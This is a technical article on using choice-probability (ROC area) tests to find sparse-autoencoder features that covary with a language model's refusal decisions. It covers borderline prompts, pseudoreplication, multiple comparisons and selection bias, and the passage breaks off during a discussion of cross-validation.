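# Testing which internal features of an AI model covary with its choices when borderline trials are few and candidate features are many

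## What a choice-covariation test measures

A choice-covariation test measures whether a quantity inside a decision-maker tends to be higher when the decision goes one way than when it goes the other. Neuroscientists developed the method on single neurons in monkeys trained to report what they saw. Researchers now ask the same question about AI language models, which refuse some requests and comply with others. They can inspect a model's internal numbers and look for ones that vary with that decision. The basic measure needs little change, but the data differ because a model has tens of thousands of internal quantities to test and comparatively few occasions on which the decision could have gone either way.

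### Trials, features and choices

The data for the test form a table. Each row is a trial, an independent pairing of internal measurements with a choice. The last column holds the choice, which has two possible values, and every other column holds a feature, which is a candidate internal variable. The small table here has invented numbers for five requests, each of which a model refuses about half the time.

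| Trial | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | comply |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | comply |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |

A feature can be a single neuron of the network. But a neuron may respond in several unrelated contexts, as Enkhbayar (2025) notes in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, and many researchers therefore measure the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. An SAE is a second network, which learns to rewrite the activations of the first (the numbers it computes at some layer while reading a text) as a much longer list with only a few non-zero entries. If *x* stands for the activations, training minimises the average of

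‖*x* − decode(encode(*x*))‖² + λ‖encode(*x*)‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction of *x*. The second, weighted by the constant λ, penalises activity in the longer list. Each entry in the list is a latent and counts as one feature. Many latents respond to something a person can name, such as a particular word or grammatical structure.

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) built a full-size table of this kind from GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. They gave the model 300 short sentences that mention two people and break off where one of the names should follow, and they averaged each SAE feature over the last three tokens (word pieces) before the answer. The table has 300 rows and 24,576 feature columns. Its last column records whether the model named the right person, which it did 239 times and failed to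 do 61 times. The arithmetic is the same when the column records refusing or complying.

For each feature, the researcher compares the values on refused trials with the values on complied trials. The usual measure is the ROC area: the probability that a random trial from one group has a higher feature value than a random trial from the other, counting ties as half. When the two groups are the two choices, neuroscientists call this area the choice probability. Writing *r*₁ for the feature's value on a random trial with the first choice and *r*₂ for its value on a random trial with the second,

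choice probability = P(*r*₁ > *r*₂) + ½ P(*r*₁ = *r*₂)

Three refusals and two compliances make six refusal-compliance pairs. Feature A is higher on the refusal in four pairs, tied at zero in one, and higher on the compliance in one. Counting the tie as half gives a choice probability of 4.5/6, or 0.75. Feature B never activates, so every pair ties and its choice probability is 0.5, which is chance level. Feature C is higher on both compliances than on any refusal, so its choice probability is 0, which is as strong an association as 1 but in the opposite direction.

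When a feature is only weakly associated with choice, its choice probability is roughly ½ + *d*/(2√π), where *d* is the difference between the feature's averages for the two choices, in units of its standard deviation (Chicharro, Panzeri and Haefner, 2021, *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses*). A choice probability of 0.55 therefore means the two averages are less than a fifth of a standard deviation apart.

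Chicharro and colleagues also use the term choice rate for the probability that an input leads to the first of the two choices. This differs from choice probability, which describes a feature rather than an input. An input is borderline when its choice rate is near one half.

### Why the analysis keeps to borderline inputs

Plainly harmful and plainly harmless requests are poorly suited to filling the table, even though they are easy to get in any quantity, because the request alone almost determines the model's choice and also determines many of the features.

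If a model refuses 49 of 50 harmful requests and one of 50 harmless ones, a feature that equals 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones has a choice probability of 0.98 across all 100. But the feature is constant within each group, so it can't separate the refusals from the compliances in either one. The 0.98 reflects the difference between the two kinds of request. If every input had a choice rate of exactly one half, knowing the input would not help predict the choice, and a feature that depends only on the input would have an expected choice probability of 0.5.

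Real models contain features of the input and features of the choice that look alike on easy cases. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied three chat models that refused between 96 and 100 percent of the requests in a standard harmful set. Harmfulness and refusal nearly always occur together on such requests, which makes it hard to tell which one the activations at a given token position follow. Zhao and colleagues therefore collected exceptions, harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, and compared their activations with the averages for refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones. At the last token of the user's instruction, the accepted harmful requests mostly resembled refused harmful ones, so activations there followed harmfulness. At the last token of the whole input, after the fixed markers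 that close the user's turn, activations followed the decision instead.

Neuroscientists have met the same ambiguity. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* (Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki, 2017) describes two hypothetical neurons in an animal that judges whether it is moving left or right. One neuron responds only to rightward motion, and the other responds only to the animal's decision that it is moving right. Because the animal nearly always decides correctly when the motion is clear, both neurons fire more as the motion turns rightward, and a plot of firing against direction looks the same for both. Zaidel and colleagues found this similarity in their recordings from two brain areas. But when they estimated the effect of motion with the choice held constant, and the effect of choice with the motion held constant, choice signals dominated in one area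 and motion signals in the other. A few neurons preferred leftward motion and rightward choices, so the two effects cancelled and the plot was nearly flat.

Much of an apparent link between an internal feature and a model's choices can disappear after controlling for inputs that affect both. In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) had four models play 144 simple two-player games and measured an internal signal for how strongly the payoffs favoured one action. All four models chose that action more often when the signal was stronger, but lopsided payoffs could produce both the stronger signal and the more consistent choice. After the researchers controlled for the payoffs, only one model kept a reliable link, with the action chosen about five percentage points more often for each standard deviation increase in the signal.

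The wording of a prompt can predict a good deal about a model's choice even when the outcome looks open. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) told models something false about a country's customs and tried to predict whether the model would resist the false claim. A predictor based only on the words of the prompt reached areas under the ROC curve of roughly 0.65 to 0.68. One based on the model's activations reached 0.79 to 0.92, and the gap between the two predictors is more informative than the activation score alone. Arif and colleagues also compared responses only within each country, so that differences between countries could not produce the result.

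A second reason to avoid easy inputs is that they leave one of the two choice groups nearly empty. At a choice rate of 0.9, thirty trials include the rarer choice only three times on average, and Chicharro and colleagues warn that such a small group samples the feature's distribution poorly. *Developmental deprivation-induced perceptual and cortical processing deficits in awake-behaving animals* computes choice probability only for sounds near the detection threshold, because the animals rarely missed the obvious ones.

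### The founding study

The measure and its name come from *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons in macaque MT* (Britten, Newsome and colleagues, 1996). Most neurons in MT, an area of the monkey's visual cortex, respond to motion, each most strongly to motion in one direction. Earlier experiments had shown that these neurons are sensitive enough to support a monkey's judgements of motion. Britten and colleagues tested whether their responses also vary with the judgement when the stimulus stays the same.

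In each trial, one of four macaques watched a field of moving dots for two seconds. A fraction of the dots, called the coherence, moved together in one direction while the rest appeared at random places. The monkey then looked towards one of two targets to report the direction, and received a drop of water or juice if it was right. The experimenters matched each display to the neuron they were recording, so that the two possible directions were its preferred direction and the opposite one. They tested several levels of coherence on either side of the monkey's threshold, typically with 15 trials per condition in a block, and repeated the blocks for as long as they could keep recording from the neuron. At low coherence, and especially at zero, where no direction was correct, the monkey made both choices for the same stimulus.

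For each neuron and each stimulus, Britten and colleagues split the trials by the monkey's choice and computed the ROC area between the two sets of firing rates. They included only cases where the monkey had made at least three correct and three incorrect decisions, which left 2,668 combinations of neuron and stimulus from 299 neurons. The average area was near 0.55. The neurons fired about 7 percent more on trials where the monkey chose their preferred direction.

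To obtain one choice probability per neuron, the researchers rescaled the firing rates within each stimulus and then combined coherence levels, keeping the preferred direction, the opposite direction and zero coherence apart. To test each value, they randomly reassigned the choices among the trials 2,000 times and recomputed the choice probability each time. They called the real value significant if it lay outside the central 95 percent of the shuffled values. Between 25 and 29 percent of the neurons had significant values, depending on the type of stimulus. In total, 229 of 876 tests were significant, and 195 of those 229 values were above 0.5.

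If no neuron had any relation to choice, about 44 of 876 tests would still pass a 5 percent criterion, half above 0.5 and half below. The 195 results above 0.5 far exceed the 22 expected by chance, whereas the 34 below are not many more than chance could produce. As a group, then, the neurons clearly tended to fire more when the monkey chose their preferred direction. It is much harder to show this for any particular neuron. Britten and colleagues point out that the typical deviation from chance, 0.05, was smaller than the expected scatter of the estimate at the number of trials they had for most cells, and that an estimate becomes reliable only at roughly 100 trials per choice. They based their strongest conclusions on data pooled across all neurons, with 20,000 to 37,000 trials for each type of stimulus. The pooled choice probability was 0.557 for the preferred direction, 0.553 for zero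 coherence and 0.534 for the opposite direction, and all three differed clearly from 0.5.

Several further experiments tested whether the stimulus could still explain the relationship between the neuron's firing and the monkey's choices. Two displays with the same coherence normally differ in where the individual dots fall, and a display with slightly more rightward motion might affect both the firing and the choice. Britten and colleagues therefore repeated exactly the same dots on every trial, and choice probability did not noticeably change. They also moved the display out of the region of space to which the neuron responds. The monkey performed the same task, but the neuron's firing was no longer relevant to it, and the positive relationship vanished. When they turned the axis of motion so that the neuron responded almost equally to the two directions, the relationship weakened but did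 not disappear. Britten and colleagues took these results as a sign that the monkey uses these neurons to decide, but later researchers have disputed this inference from covariation to cause.

Choice probability has held up reasonably well as a measure. In *Reassessing Choice Probability*, Pletenev, Born and colleagues (2026) gathered 150 estimates from 59 macaque studies. The estimates varied widely, but differences in how sensitive the neurons were to the stimulus explained much of the variation, since more sensitive neurons tend to have higher choice probabilities. Britten and colleagues had seen the same tendency, but in only two of their four monkeys.

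### From one test to thousands

In the invented table, feature C separates the choices perfectly, but this is still weak evidence that the feature is related to them. The null hypothesis is that feature C's values have nothing to do with the choices. In that case, the two "comply" labels could have landed on any two of the five trials, with all ten arrangements equally likely. One arrangement gives a choice probability of 0 and another gives 1, so two of the ten are at least as extreme as the observed result. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, which here is 0.2.

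Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size. With five trials and the conventional threshold of 0.05, the shuffling test has no power, because even a feature that tracks the choices perfectly cannot reach the threshold. Adding trials increases the power.

Suppose a larger table has 100 features, of which ten truly covary with the choice, and enough trials for a power of one half. At the 0.05 threshold, the test will on average detect five of the ten and produce 4.5 false positives from the other 90. The false discovery rate, which is the expected share of significant features that are spurious, is therefore nearly half. The family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive among all the features tested, is about 99 percent if the 90 tests are independent. A researcher who wants a list of promising candidates may tolerate some false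 discoveries, but one who intends to build an argument on a single feature will want a low family-wise error rate.

Britten and colleagues could largely set aside the problem of multiple comparisons. They recorded one neuron at a time, each with its own set of trials, and mainly wanted to know whether neurons in MT covary with choice at all. A few dozen false positives among 876 tests would not change the answer. But a researcher searching through SAE features wants to know which ones covary, and the results would mix false positives with features that do. With 24,576 features and no correction, more than 1,200 would pass the 0.05 threshold by chance alone.

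Borderline trials are also scarce. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts under 20 sampling settings each and labeled the answers as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Only 7.9 percent of the prompts, about 69, fell into the most unstable band, where the most frequent label covered 40 to 60 percent of the answers. A researcher starting with a collection of this size would have to test some 25,000 features against the model's choices on the same few dozen borderline inputs.

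## How many inputs are borderline, and what counts as one trial

The estimate of 69 borderline prompts is rough because of how Larsen produced and labelled the answers. Larsen took 491 prompts from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench, two standard collections of harmful requests, and ran each prompt through four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt at 20 sampling settings, which combined five random seeds with four temperatures (a higher temperature makes word choice more random). Another model, the judge, labelled the 70,080 answers. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the prompts were ones whose answers did not all get the same label.

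Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. On these 112 prompts, the most frequent label covered an average of 57 percent of the answers. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its most frequent label covers fewer than 16 of the 20 answers. This was true of 89 percent of the copyright prompts, 22 percent of the hacking prompts and none of the 15 self-harm prompts. The categories are approximate because they come from keyword matching, but copyright requests would still dominate a set of borderline prompts from this collection, which makes topic a possible confound.

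### Why the unstable band is only a rough count

Larsen's three labels make even splits look more common than they are. One request for copyrighted content drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones. The most frequent label covers 55 percent of the responses, which puts the request in the most unstable band, but if partial answers count as compliance, the model complied 18 times out of 20. Another request drew 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full ones, which is an even split if partial answers count as compliance and 17 refusals out of 20 if they count as refusals.

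Larsen rescored the answers with two labels, compliance and refusal. Averaged over the four models, the share of unstable prompts fell from 10.2 percent to 5.3 percent when partial answers counted as compliance, and to 4.8 percent when they counted as refusal. That leaves 42 to 46 unstable prompts per model, some with answers split as unevenly as 15 to 5.

The judge also adds noise. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 prompts, but the judge labelled the answers inconsistently for nine of those prompts. The same happened with only one of 643 prompts for Llama 3.1. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) compared a different automated judge with a human rater on 200 answers. With only two labels, safe and unsafe, they agreed on 80 percent of the answers.

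Wrong labels also weaken any real association between a feature and the choice. If a share *e* of the answers in each labelled group belongs in the other group, and the errors are unrelated to the feature, a choice probability of ½ + δ shrinks to ½ + (1 − 2*e*)δ. For example, 0.60 becomes 0.58 if one label in ten is wrong, and 0.56 if one in five is wrong.

Pooling temperatures blurs the count further, because an input's choice rate depends on the sampling settings. If the first word of the answer settles the choice and only two first words are possible, log-odds of *L* at temperature 1 become *L*/*T* at temperature *T*. A prompt that the model refuses 60 percent of the time at temperature 1 would be refused 79 percent of the time at temperature 0.3, while an exactly even prompt would stay even. Lower temperatures therefore leave fewer borderline inputs. Larsen found the same tendency in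 Llama 3.1, where the share of prompts with mixed results across five seeds rose from 5.1 percent at temperature 0 to 23.6 percent at temperature 1.

### Other measurements of split decisions

Broadwater and Broadwater sampled far more answers per prompt, at a temperature of 0.2, and counted the prompts that produced at least one unsafe answer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) studied moral decisions rather than safety decisions in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They asked four models who was at fault in everyday disputes posted on Reddit, and repeated each question three times.

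| Study | Inputs | Answers per input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen | 876 harmful prompts | 20 | 18–28% received more than one label |
| Broadwater and Broadwater, Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,694 safety prompts | 150 | 27% produced an unsafe answer at least once |
| Broadwater and Broadwater, Gemma 3n E4B | 5,694 safety prompts | 150 | 5% produced an unsafe answer at least once |
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | 2,939 moral disputes | 3 | 4–13% received more than one verdict |

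These percentages are not directly comparable, because the chance of seeing a mixed result grows with the number of answers. An input with a choice rate of 0.1 gives mixed results in three answers 27 percent of the time, and in 20 answers 88 percent of the time. An input can also give mixed results without being borderline. Among prompts that produced at least one unsafe answer, the average rate of unsafe answers was about 28 percent for Qwen and 12 percent for Gemma (the overall rate divided by the share of such prompts), so many of these prompts must have rates well away from one half.

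None of this settles how often the largest current models split. Larsen leaves open whether models beyond 12 billion parameters behave the same way.

### Estimating a choice rate

The usual estimate of a choice rate *p* is the share of *n* sampled answers that show the first choice. Its standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

which for *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 20 is 0.11. An evenly split prompt can therefore easily show 8 or 12 refusals in 20, and a researcher might reasonably accept any prompt in that range as borderline. But a prompt with a true rate of 0.3 also lands in the range about 23 percent of the time, and a truly even prompt misses it 26 percent of the time.

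The errors matter more when lopsided prompts are common. In a collection with 40 prompts at a true refusal rate of 0.5 and 120 at 0.3, the 8-to-12 rule would accept about 29 of the first group and 27 of the second, so nearly half of the accepted prompts would not be borderline. With 100 answers per prompt, the standard error falls to 0.05, and a prompt at 0.3 gets between 40 and 60 refusals only about 2 percent of the time.

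A researcher can discard most of the clear cases after five answers per prompt, rather than collecting 100 for every prompt, since a truly even prompt gives five identical choices only 6 percent of the time. The remaining prompts then need a fresh set of answers, because selecting on the first set favours prompts that looked mixed by luck. Broadwater and Broadwater ran separate rounds of five and 150 answers, and of the 84 Gemma prompts that produced an unsafe answer in the short round, eight produced none in the long one.

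They also ranked the prompts that had produced no unsafe answer in the short round by how similar in meaning they were to the prompts that had. For Qwen, the top tenth of this ranking contained 2.4 times as many prompts that later produced an unsafe answer as a random tenth would. Testing prompts similar to known borderline ones is therefore likely to find more, although the new ones will tend to share a topic with the old.

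Another approach is to compute a score from the model's output probabilities, without sampling. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the log-probability that an answer from Llama 3.2 3B begins with "I can't". This phrase accounted for about 88 percent of the refusals among 11,000 labelled answers, but the score separated refused from accepted prompts with an ROC area of only 0.764. The score has no sampling error, but it is too crude to replace a choice rate. It could help decide which prompts to sample first.

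### Why repeated answers are not separate trials

Sampling each of 70 borderline prompts 20 times would yield 1,400 answers, but it would not solve the shortage of trials, because a model computes the same activations each time it processes the same prompt. Chance enters only when the sampler draws the first token of the answer.

The one exception is rounding error, which depends on details such as how many prompts the hardware processes together. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, varied that number for three models and compared each model's activations at the last token of the prompt. In 32-bit arithmetic, at least 99.9 percent of the activation vectors from two of the models were bit-identical, and the third model's differed only by tiny rounding errors. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the activations typically differed by 0.5 to 1.3 percent, with no consistent direction.

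Rounding aside, a feature measured at the end of the prompt has the same value for all 20 answers. Every refusal-compliance pair within that prompt is therefore a tie, and the feature's choice probability there is exactly 0.5, whatever the feature represents. If the 1,400 answers are pooled, any association must come from differences between prompts. For example, the feature might be higher on prompts with a choice rate of 0.6 than on prompts with a rate of 0.4. The sample size for such a relationship is 70 prompts, however many times the researcher samples each one.

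Treating the 1,400 rows as independent is a case of false replication, which the ecologist Hurlbert called pseudoreplication. The damage depends on how much the choice rates differ. A feature unrelated to the choice will still be slightly higher, by luck, on prompts with higher choice rates, and sampling each prompt 20 times repeats the same luck 20 times. A formula from survey statistics, Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to the evaluation of language models, gives the factor by which this increases the variance:

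design effect = 1 + ρ(*n* − 1)

*n* is the number of answers per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between the choices in two answers to the same prompt. If the choice rates are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, ρ is about 0.053 and the design effect is 2.0. For a feature that is constant within each prompt, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5 percent will then have an actual rate of about 17 percent if the answers are treated as independent. Across 24,576 unrelated features, this produces roughly 4,100 false positives instead of 1,200. If the choice rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the false-positive rate reaches 47 percent. If every rate is exactly one half, ρ is zero and the test is valid, but the choice rate doesn't vary between prompts, so no such feature can covary with it.

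For averages such as a refusal rate, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) corrects the standard error by treating related answers as a cluster. To the ordinary variance of the mean it adds

Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*) / *N*²

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different scores in the same cluster, *s̄* is the overall mean and *N* is the total number of scores. When answers to one prompt tend to fall on the same side of the mean, the added term is positive and the error grows. The correction needs enough clusters to work well. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50, which 70 prompts would meet but the 42 to 46 from Larsen's two-way scoring would not.

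Different prompts can also be too alike to count separately. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups a prompt, its paraphrases and every answer to any of them into one cluster, which reduces one set of 195 rows to 75 clusters. Computing one comparison on clusters rather than rows reduced the result by less than 3 percent. Since clustering may hardly change the estimate, the main reason to do it is to get the uncertainty right.

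For features measured at the end of the prompt, each prompt counts as one trial. The simplest table has one row per prompt, with one sampled answer as the choice. The other 19 answers help estimate the choice rate, which can replace the single choice as the outcome.

### Where the variation can come from

This restriction did not apply to the monkey experiments, because the neurons fired differently from one trial to the next even when Britten and colleagues replayed exactly the same dots. With a language model, a researcher has to find or create such variation within a single prompt.

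Researchers can measure features after the model has begun its answer. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), three models each answered one harmful prompt 100 times. The prompt included a jailbreak, which is text meant to keep the model from refusing. A linear classifier then predicted refusal or compliance from the activations at the first, third, fifth and tenth tokens of each answer. It worked well for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, but much less well for Mistral 7B, whose answers were unevenly split between the two outcomes.

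The 100 answers are independent trials in this design, but covariation means something different because the features are measured after the answer has begun. By the tenth token, an answer may already contain most of an apology, and a feature that responds to apologies would predict the refusal without having contributed to it. To rule this out, a researcher would need to compare answers whose text is the same up to the point of measurement. The result also applies to only one prompt, and other prompts might involve other features.

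Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering, so the outcome has more room to change after the prompt. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) sampled five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers from each chain, and scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). For a version of Llama 8B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the average standard deviation of the scores was 0.212 across all the answers to a prompt and 0.108 across answers that shared a chain. For GPT-OSS-20B, the figures were 0.045 and 0.003. The five answers from each of that model's chains get nearly the same score, so 25 answers amount to about five trials.

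The outcome may be nearly settled well before the reasoning ends. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, cut chains of thought short and sampled eight final answers from each fragment. They measured disagreement as 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of refusals, so an even split scores 1. If each answer were a fair coin flip, the average score would be 0.875. Given only the first 20 percent of the reasoning, all four models averaged below 0.2. A feature measured after that point will mostly covary with an outcome the earlier text has already determined.

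Adding random noise to the activations would come closer to the monkey experiments. A researcher could run the same borderline prompt many times, adding a different small random vector at one layer each time, and record the later features and the choice. Each run would be one trial. Because the prompt stays the same, differences between prompts could not explain why a feature covaried with the choice. The feature might still have no influence of its own, since one random vector shifts many features at once, including some that may affect the choice more. Choosing the size of the noise is also difficult, because too little rarely changes the choice and too much produces activations that the model would never have in normal use.

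Rounding error already adds a little noise of this kind, but it seldom changes the decision. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) compares repeated runs in which the model always took its most probable next token. Only 12 to 58 percent of the answers were identical from run to run, but the verdict of refusal or compliance changed in 1.0 to 4.3 percent of cases. Some of those changes probably began partway through the answer, too late for a feature measured at the end of the prompt to predict them.

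The remaining source of variation is a different input for every trial. Ri and colleagues used this design to predict refusal from activations at the first token of the chain of thought, with one chain per prompt and several thousand prompts per model. The ROC areas were between 0.84 and 0.95, whereas the identity of that first token predicted almost nothing. Covariation here means that prompts that produce a certain internal state tend to end in refusal. As in the monkey trials with fresh random dots, a detail of the input may affect both the feature and the choice. The design has the advantage of measuring features before the answer begins, so they cannot simply reflect what the model has already written, but it provides only as many trials as there are borderline inputs.

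## The ROC area and its errors when trials are few

If each borderline prompt counts as one trial, a researcher may have only a few dozen trials. With so few, the ROC area of a feature unrelated to the choice can be far from 0.5. The distance depends on the numbers of refusals and compliances, and on whether the researcher picked the feature and the direction of the effect before looking at the choices.

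### Counting pairs

The table below lists ten invented trials in order of one neuron's activation. The model refused five of the prompts and complied with the other five.

| Rank | Activation | Choice | Compliances ranked below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | comply | |
| 2 | −0.3 | refuse | 1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | comply | |
| 4 | 0.3 | comply | |
| 5 | 0.5 | refuse | 3 |
| 6 | 0.8 | comply | |
| 7 | 1.2 | refuse | 4 |
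| 8 | 1.4 | refuse | 4 |
| 9 | 1.7 | comply | |
| 10 | 2.1 | refuse | 5 |

Five refusals and five compliances make 25 pairs. The refusal has the higher activation in 1 + 3 + 4 + 4 + 5 = 17 of them, so the ROC area is 17/25, or 0.68.

The count of 17 is the Mann-Whitney statistic *U*, which statisticians have used since the 1940s to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another. Ranks give the same number. The refusals have ranks 2, 5, 7, 8 and 10, which add up to 32. If all five refusals had been at the bottom, their ranks would have added up to 15, and every compliance that falls below a refusal raises the sum by one. Hence *U* = 32 − 15 = 17. With *n*₁ refusals, *n*₀ compliances and a refusal rank sum of *W*,

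*U* = *W* − *n*₁(*n*₁ + 1)/2  and  ROC area = *U*/(*n*₁*n*₀)

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, used this equivalence to give radiologists a standard error for the area. The equivalence also means that only the order of the values matters, so doubling every activation, or taking logarithms when all are positive, leaves the area unchanged.

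### The standard error of an unrelated feature

For a feature unrelated to the choice and without ties, *U* has mean *n*₁*n*₀/2 and variance *n*₁*n*₀(*n*₁ + *n*₀ + 1)/12, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Mann-Whitney test*. Dividing *U* by *n*₁*n*₀ gives an area with mean one half and

variance = (*n*₁ + *n*₀ + 1)/(12*n*₁*n*₀)

The standard error is the square root of this. With *K* trials at a choice rate of *p*, there are about *Kp* trials with one choice and *K*(1 − *p*) with the other, so the standard error is close to

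1/√(12*Kp*(1 − *p*))

Chicharro and colleagues use this shorter form for neurons with a choice probability near 0.5.

| Refusals | Compliances | Exact standard error | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.191 | 0.183 |
| 27 | 3 | 0.179 | 0.176 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.092 | 0.091 |
| 35 | 35 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.041 | 0.041 |

The 0.68 from the ten invented trials is less than one standard error above 0.5, so it could easily be due to chance. Because the split in the row with 27 refusals and 3 compliances is so uneven, its thirty trials give hardly more precision than ten balanced ones. A split of 15 against 15 would reduce the standard error to 0.107. Chicharro and colleagues computed a choice probability for a stimulus only if they had at least 15 trials in total and four for each choice. At that minimum the standard error is 0.17, more than three times the typical deviation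 of 0.05 that Britten and colleagues found in their neurons.

The precision of the ROC area depends on the number of trials, not the number of pairs compared. With 20 refusals and 20 compliances, the calculation compares 400 pairs, but each trial appears in 20 of them, so one refusal with an unusually high activation raises the score of all 20. Treating the pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.025, which is too small.

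The estimates are also roughly normally distributed even in quite small samples. Mann and Whitney (1947), in *On a Test of Whether one of Two Random Variables is Stochastically Larger*, tabulated the exact distribution of *U* for groups of up to eight and found it almost normal when both groups had eight members. The normal approximation is worse in the far tails, which matter when a researcher searches thousands of features.

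### When the estimate is unbiased

The expected score of each refusal-compliance pair is, by definition, the feature's true choice probability. The estimated area is the average of these scores, so its expected value is also the true choice probability, however few trials there are and even when pairs share trials. Purushothaman and Casagrande (2013), in *A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses*, prove this for the pair-counting formulas that neuroscientists apply to continuous responses, and show that the variance falls in inverse proportion to the number of trials.

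The argument holds only if the researcher chooses the feature and the direction of comparison without looking at the choices in these trials. Several common practices violate this condition, or replace the fixed feature with a score that depends on the data.

### Choosing the direction afterwards

A feature that is lower on refusals is as interesting as one that is higher, so a researcher may subtract any area below 0.5 from 1, reporting 0.32 as 0.68. For an unrelated feature whose original area is normally distributed around 0.5, the reported area then averages √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard errors above 0.5. With five trials of each choice, the mean over all 252 possible arrangements of the choices is 0.656.

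The same practice makes weak effects hard to distinguish from no effect. With 20 trials of each choice, a feature with a true choice probability of 0.55 would have an average reported area of about 0.58, compared with 0.57 for an unrelated feature.

Britten and colleagues avoided the problem because they knew each neuron's preferred direction of motion before they computed its choice probability. An SAE feature has no comparable preferred choice, but a researcher can set its direction using separate trials, for example by checking whether the feature is higher on plainly harmful requests that the model refuses than on plainly harmless ones that it accepts. The sign could differ on borderline inputs, but a wrong guess would show up as an area below 0.5. Without such trials, the researcher can leave areas below 0.5 as they are.

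### Reporting the largest of thousands

The bias is much larger when a researcher computes the area for every feature and reports the highest. The largest of *N* independent estimates usually lies near the value that a single estimate exceeds with probability 1/*N*. For the 24,576 features in the GPT-2 table described earlier, that value is far into the upper tail of the distribution of single estimates.

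At five against five, one arrangement in 252 puts all the refusals above all the compliances. Among 24,576 unrelated features without ties, about 98 would therefore have an area of exactly 1, and another 98 an area of exactly 0. At 20 against 20 perfect separation is very unlikely, but the exact distribution of *U* still gives an average of about 0.86 for the largest area. It rises to 0.87 if the researcher also accepts either direction. (The normal approximation would give 0.89, because its tails are too heavy here.)

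| Refusals and compliances | Direction fixed in advance | Direction chosen afterwards | Largest of 24,576, either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| 27 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 20 and 20 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| 35 and 35 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 100 and 100 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

These are average areas for features with no relation to the choice. The last column assumes that the features are independent and their values rarely tie. Features in a real model are correlated, so searching them is like searching fewer independent features, which lowers the maximum somewhat. Even so, a top score of 0.8 from a few dozen borderline prompts is about what a search over noise would produce.

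The usual confidence interval accounts for the scatter of one estimate around its true value, but not for the search across many features that picked out that estimate. For an area of 0.87 with 20 trials of each choice, the Hanley-McNeil formula (explained below) gives a standard error of 0.058 and an interval from 0.76 to 0.98, which is well above 0.5.

Selection also inflates the areas of features with real effects, since those that reach the top of the list tend to be ones whose errors happened to be positive. Measuring the selected feature again on fresh trials gives an unbiased area, because the feature and direction are fixed in advance. With 40 borderline prompts, however, holding back half leaves ten refusals and ten compliances for the second measurement, which gives the area a standard error of 0.13.

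### Scoring a trained classifier

Researchers often combine many features into one score by training a classifier to predict the choice, as Ri and colleagues did with activations at the start of the chain of thought. The ROC area of this score measures how well the features together predict the choice. Because the classifier, unlike a single feature, is fitted to the choices, the area is badly inflated if it is computed on the training trials.

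A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results and a constant. With 40 trials and 39 or more features, some set of weights almost always reproduces the 40 choices exactly, whatever they are. A classifier with thousands of inputs can therefore reach an ROC area of 1 on its training trials even when the choices are shuffled.

The usual remedy is cross-validation. The researcher divides the trials into, say, ten folds, trains the classifier on nine, scores the tenth, and repeats until every trial has a score from a classifier that was not trained on it. Features must also be selected inside this loop, because picking the 20 features with the highest areas across all 40 trials lets the held-out trials influence the classifier. *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* (Parker, Günter and Bedo, 2007) describes this as a known source of optimistic results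 in genetics, where researchers also search thousands of variables with few samples.

### How pooling folds pushes the area below one half

Parker and colleagues were mainly concerned with an error in the opposite direction, which can occur when researchers pool the scores from all ten cross-validation folds to compute one ROC area. Each fold's scores come from a different classifier, and this can make an uninformative set of features look worse than chance.

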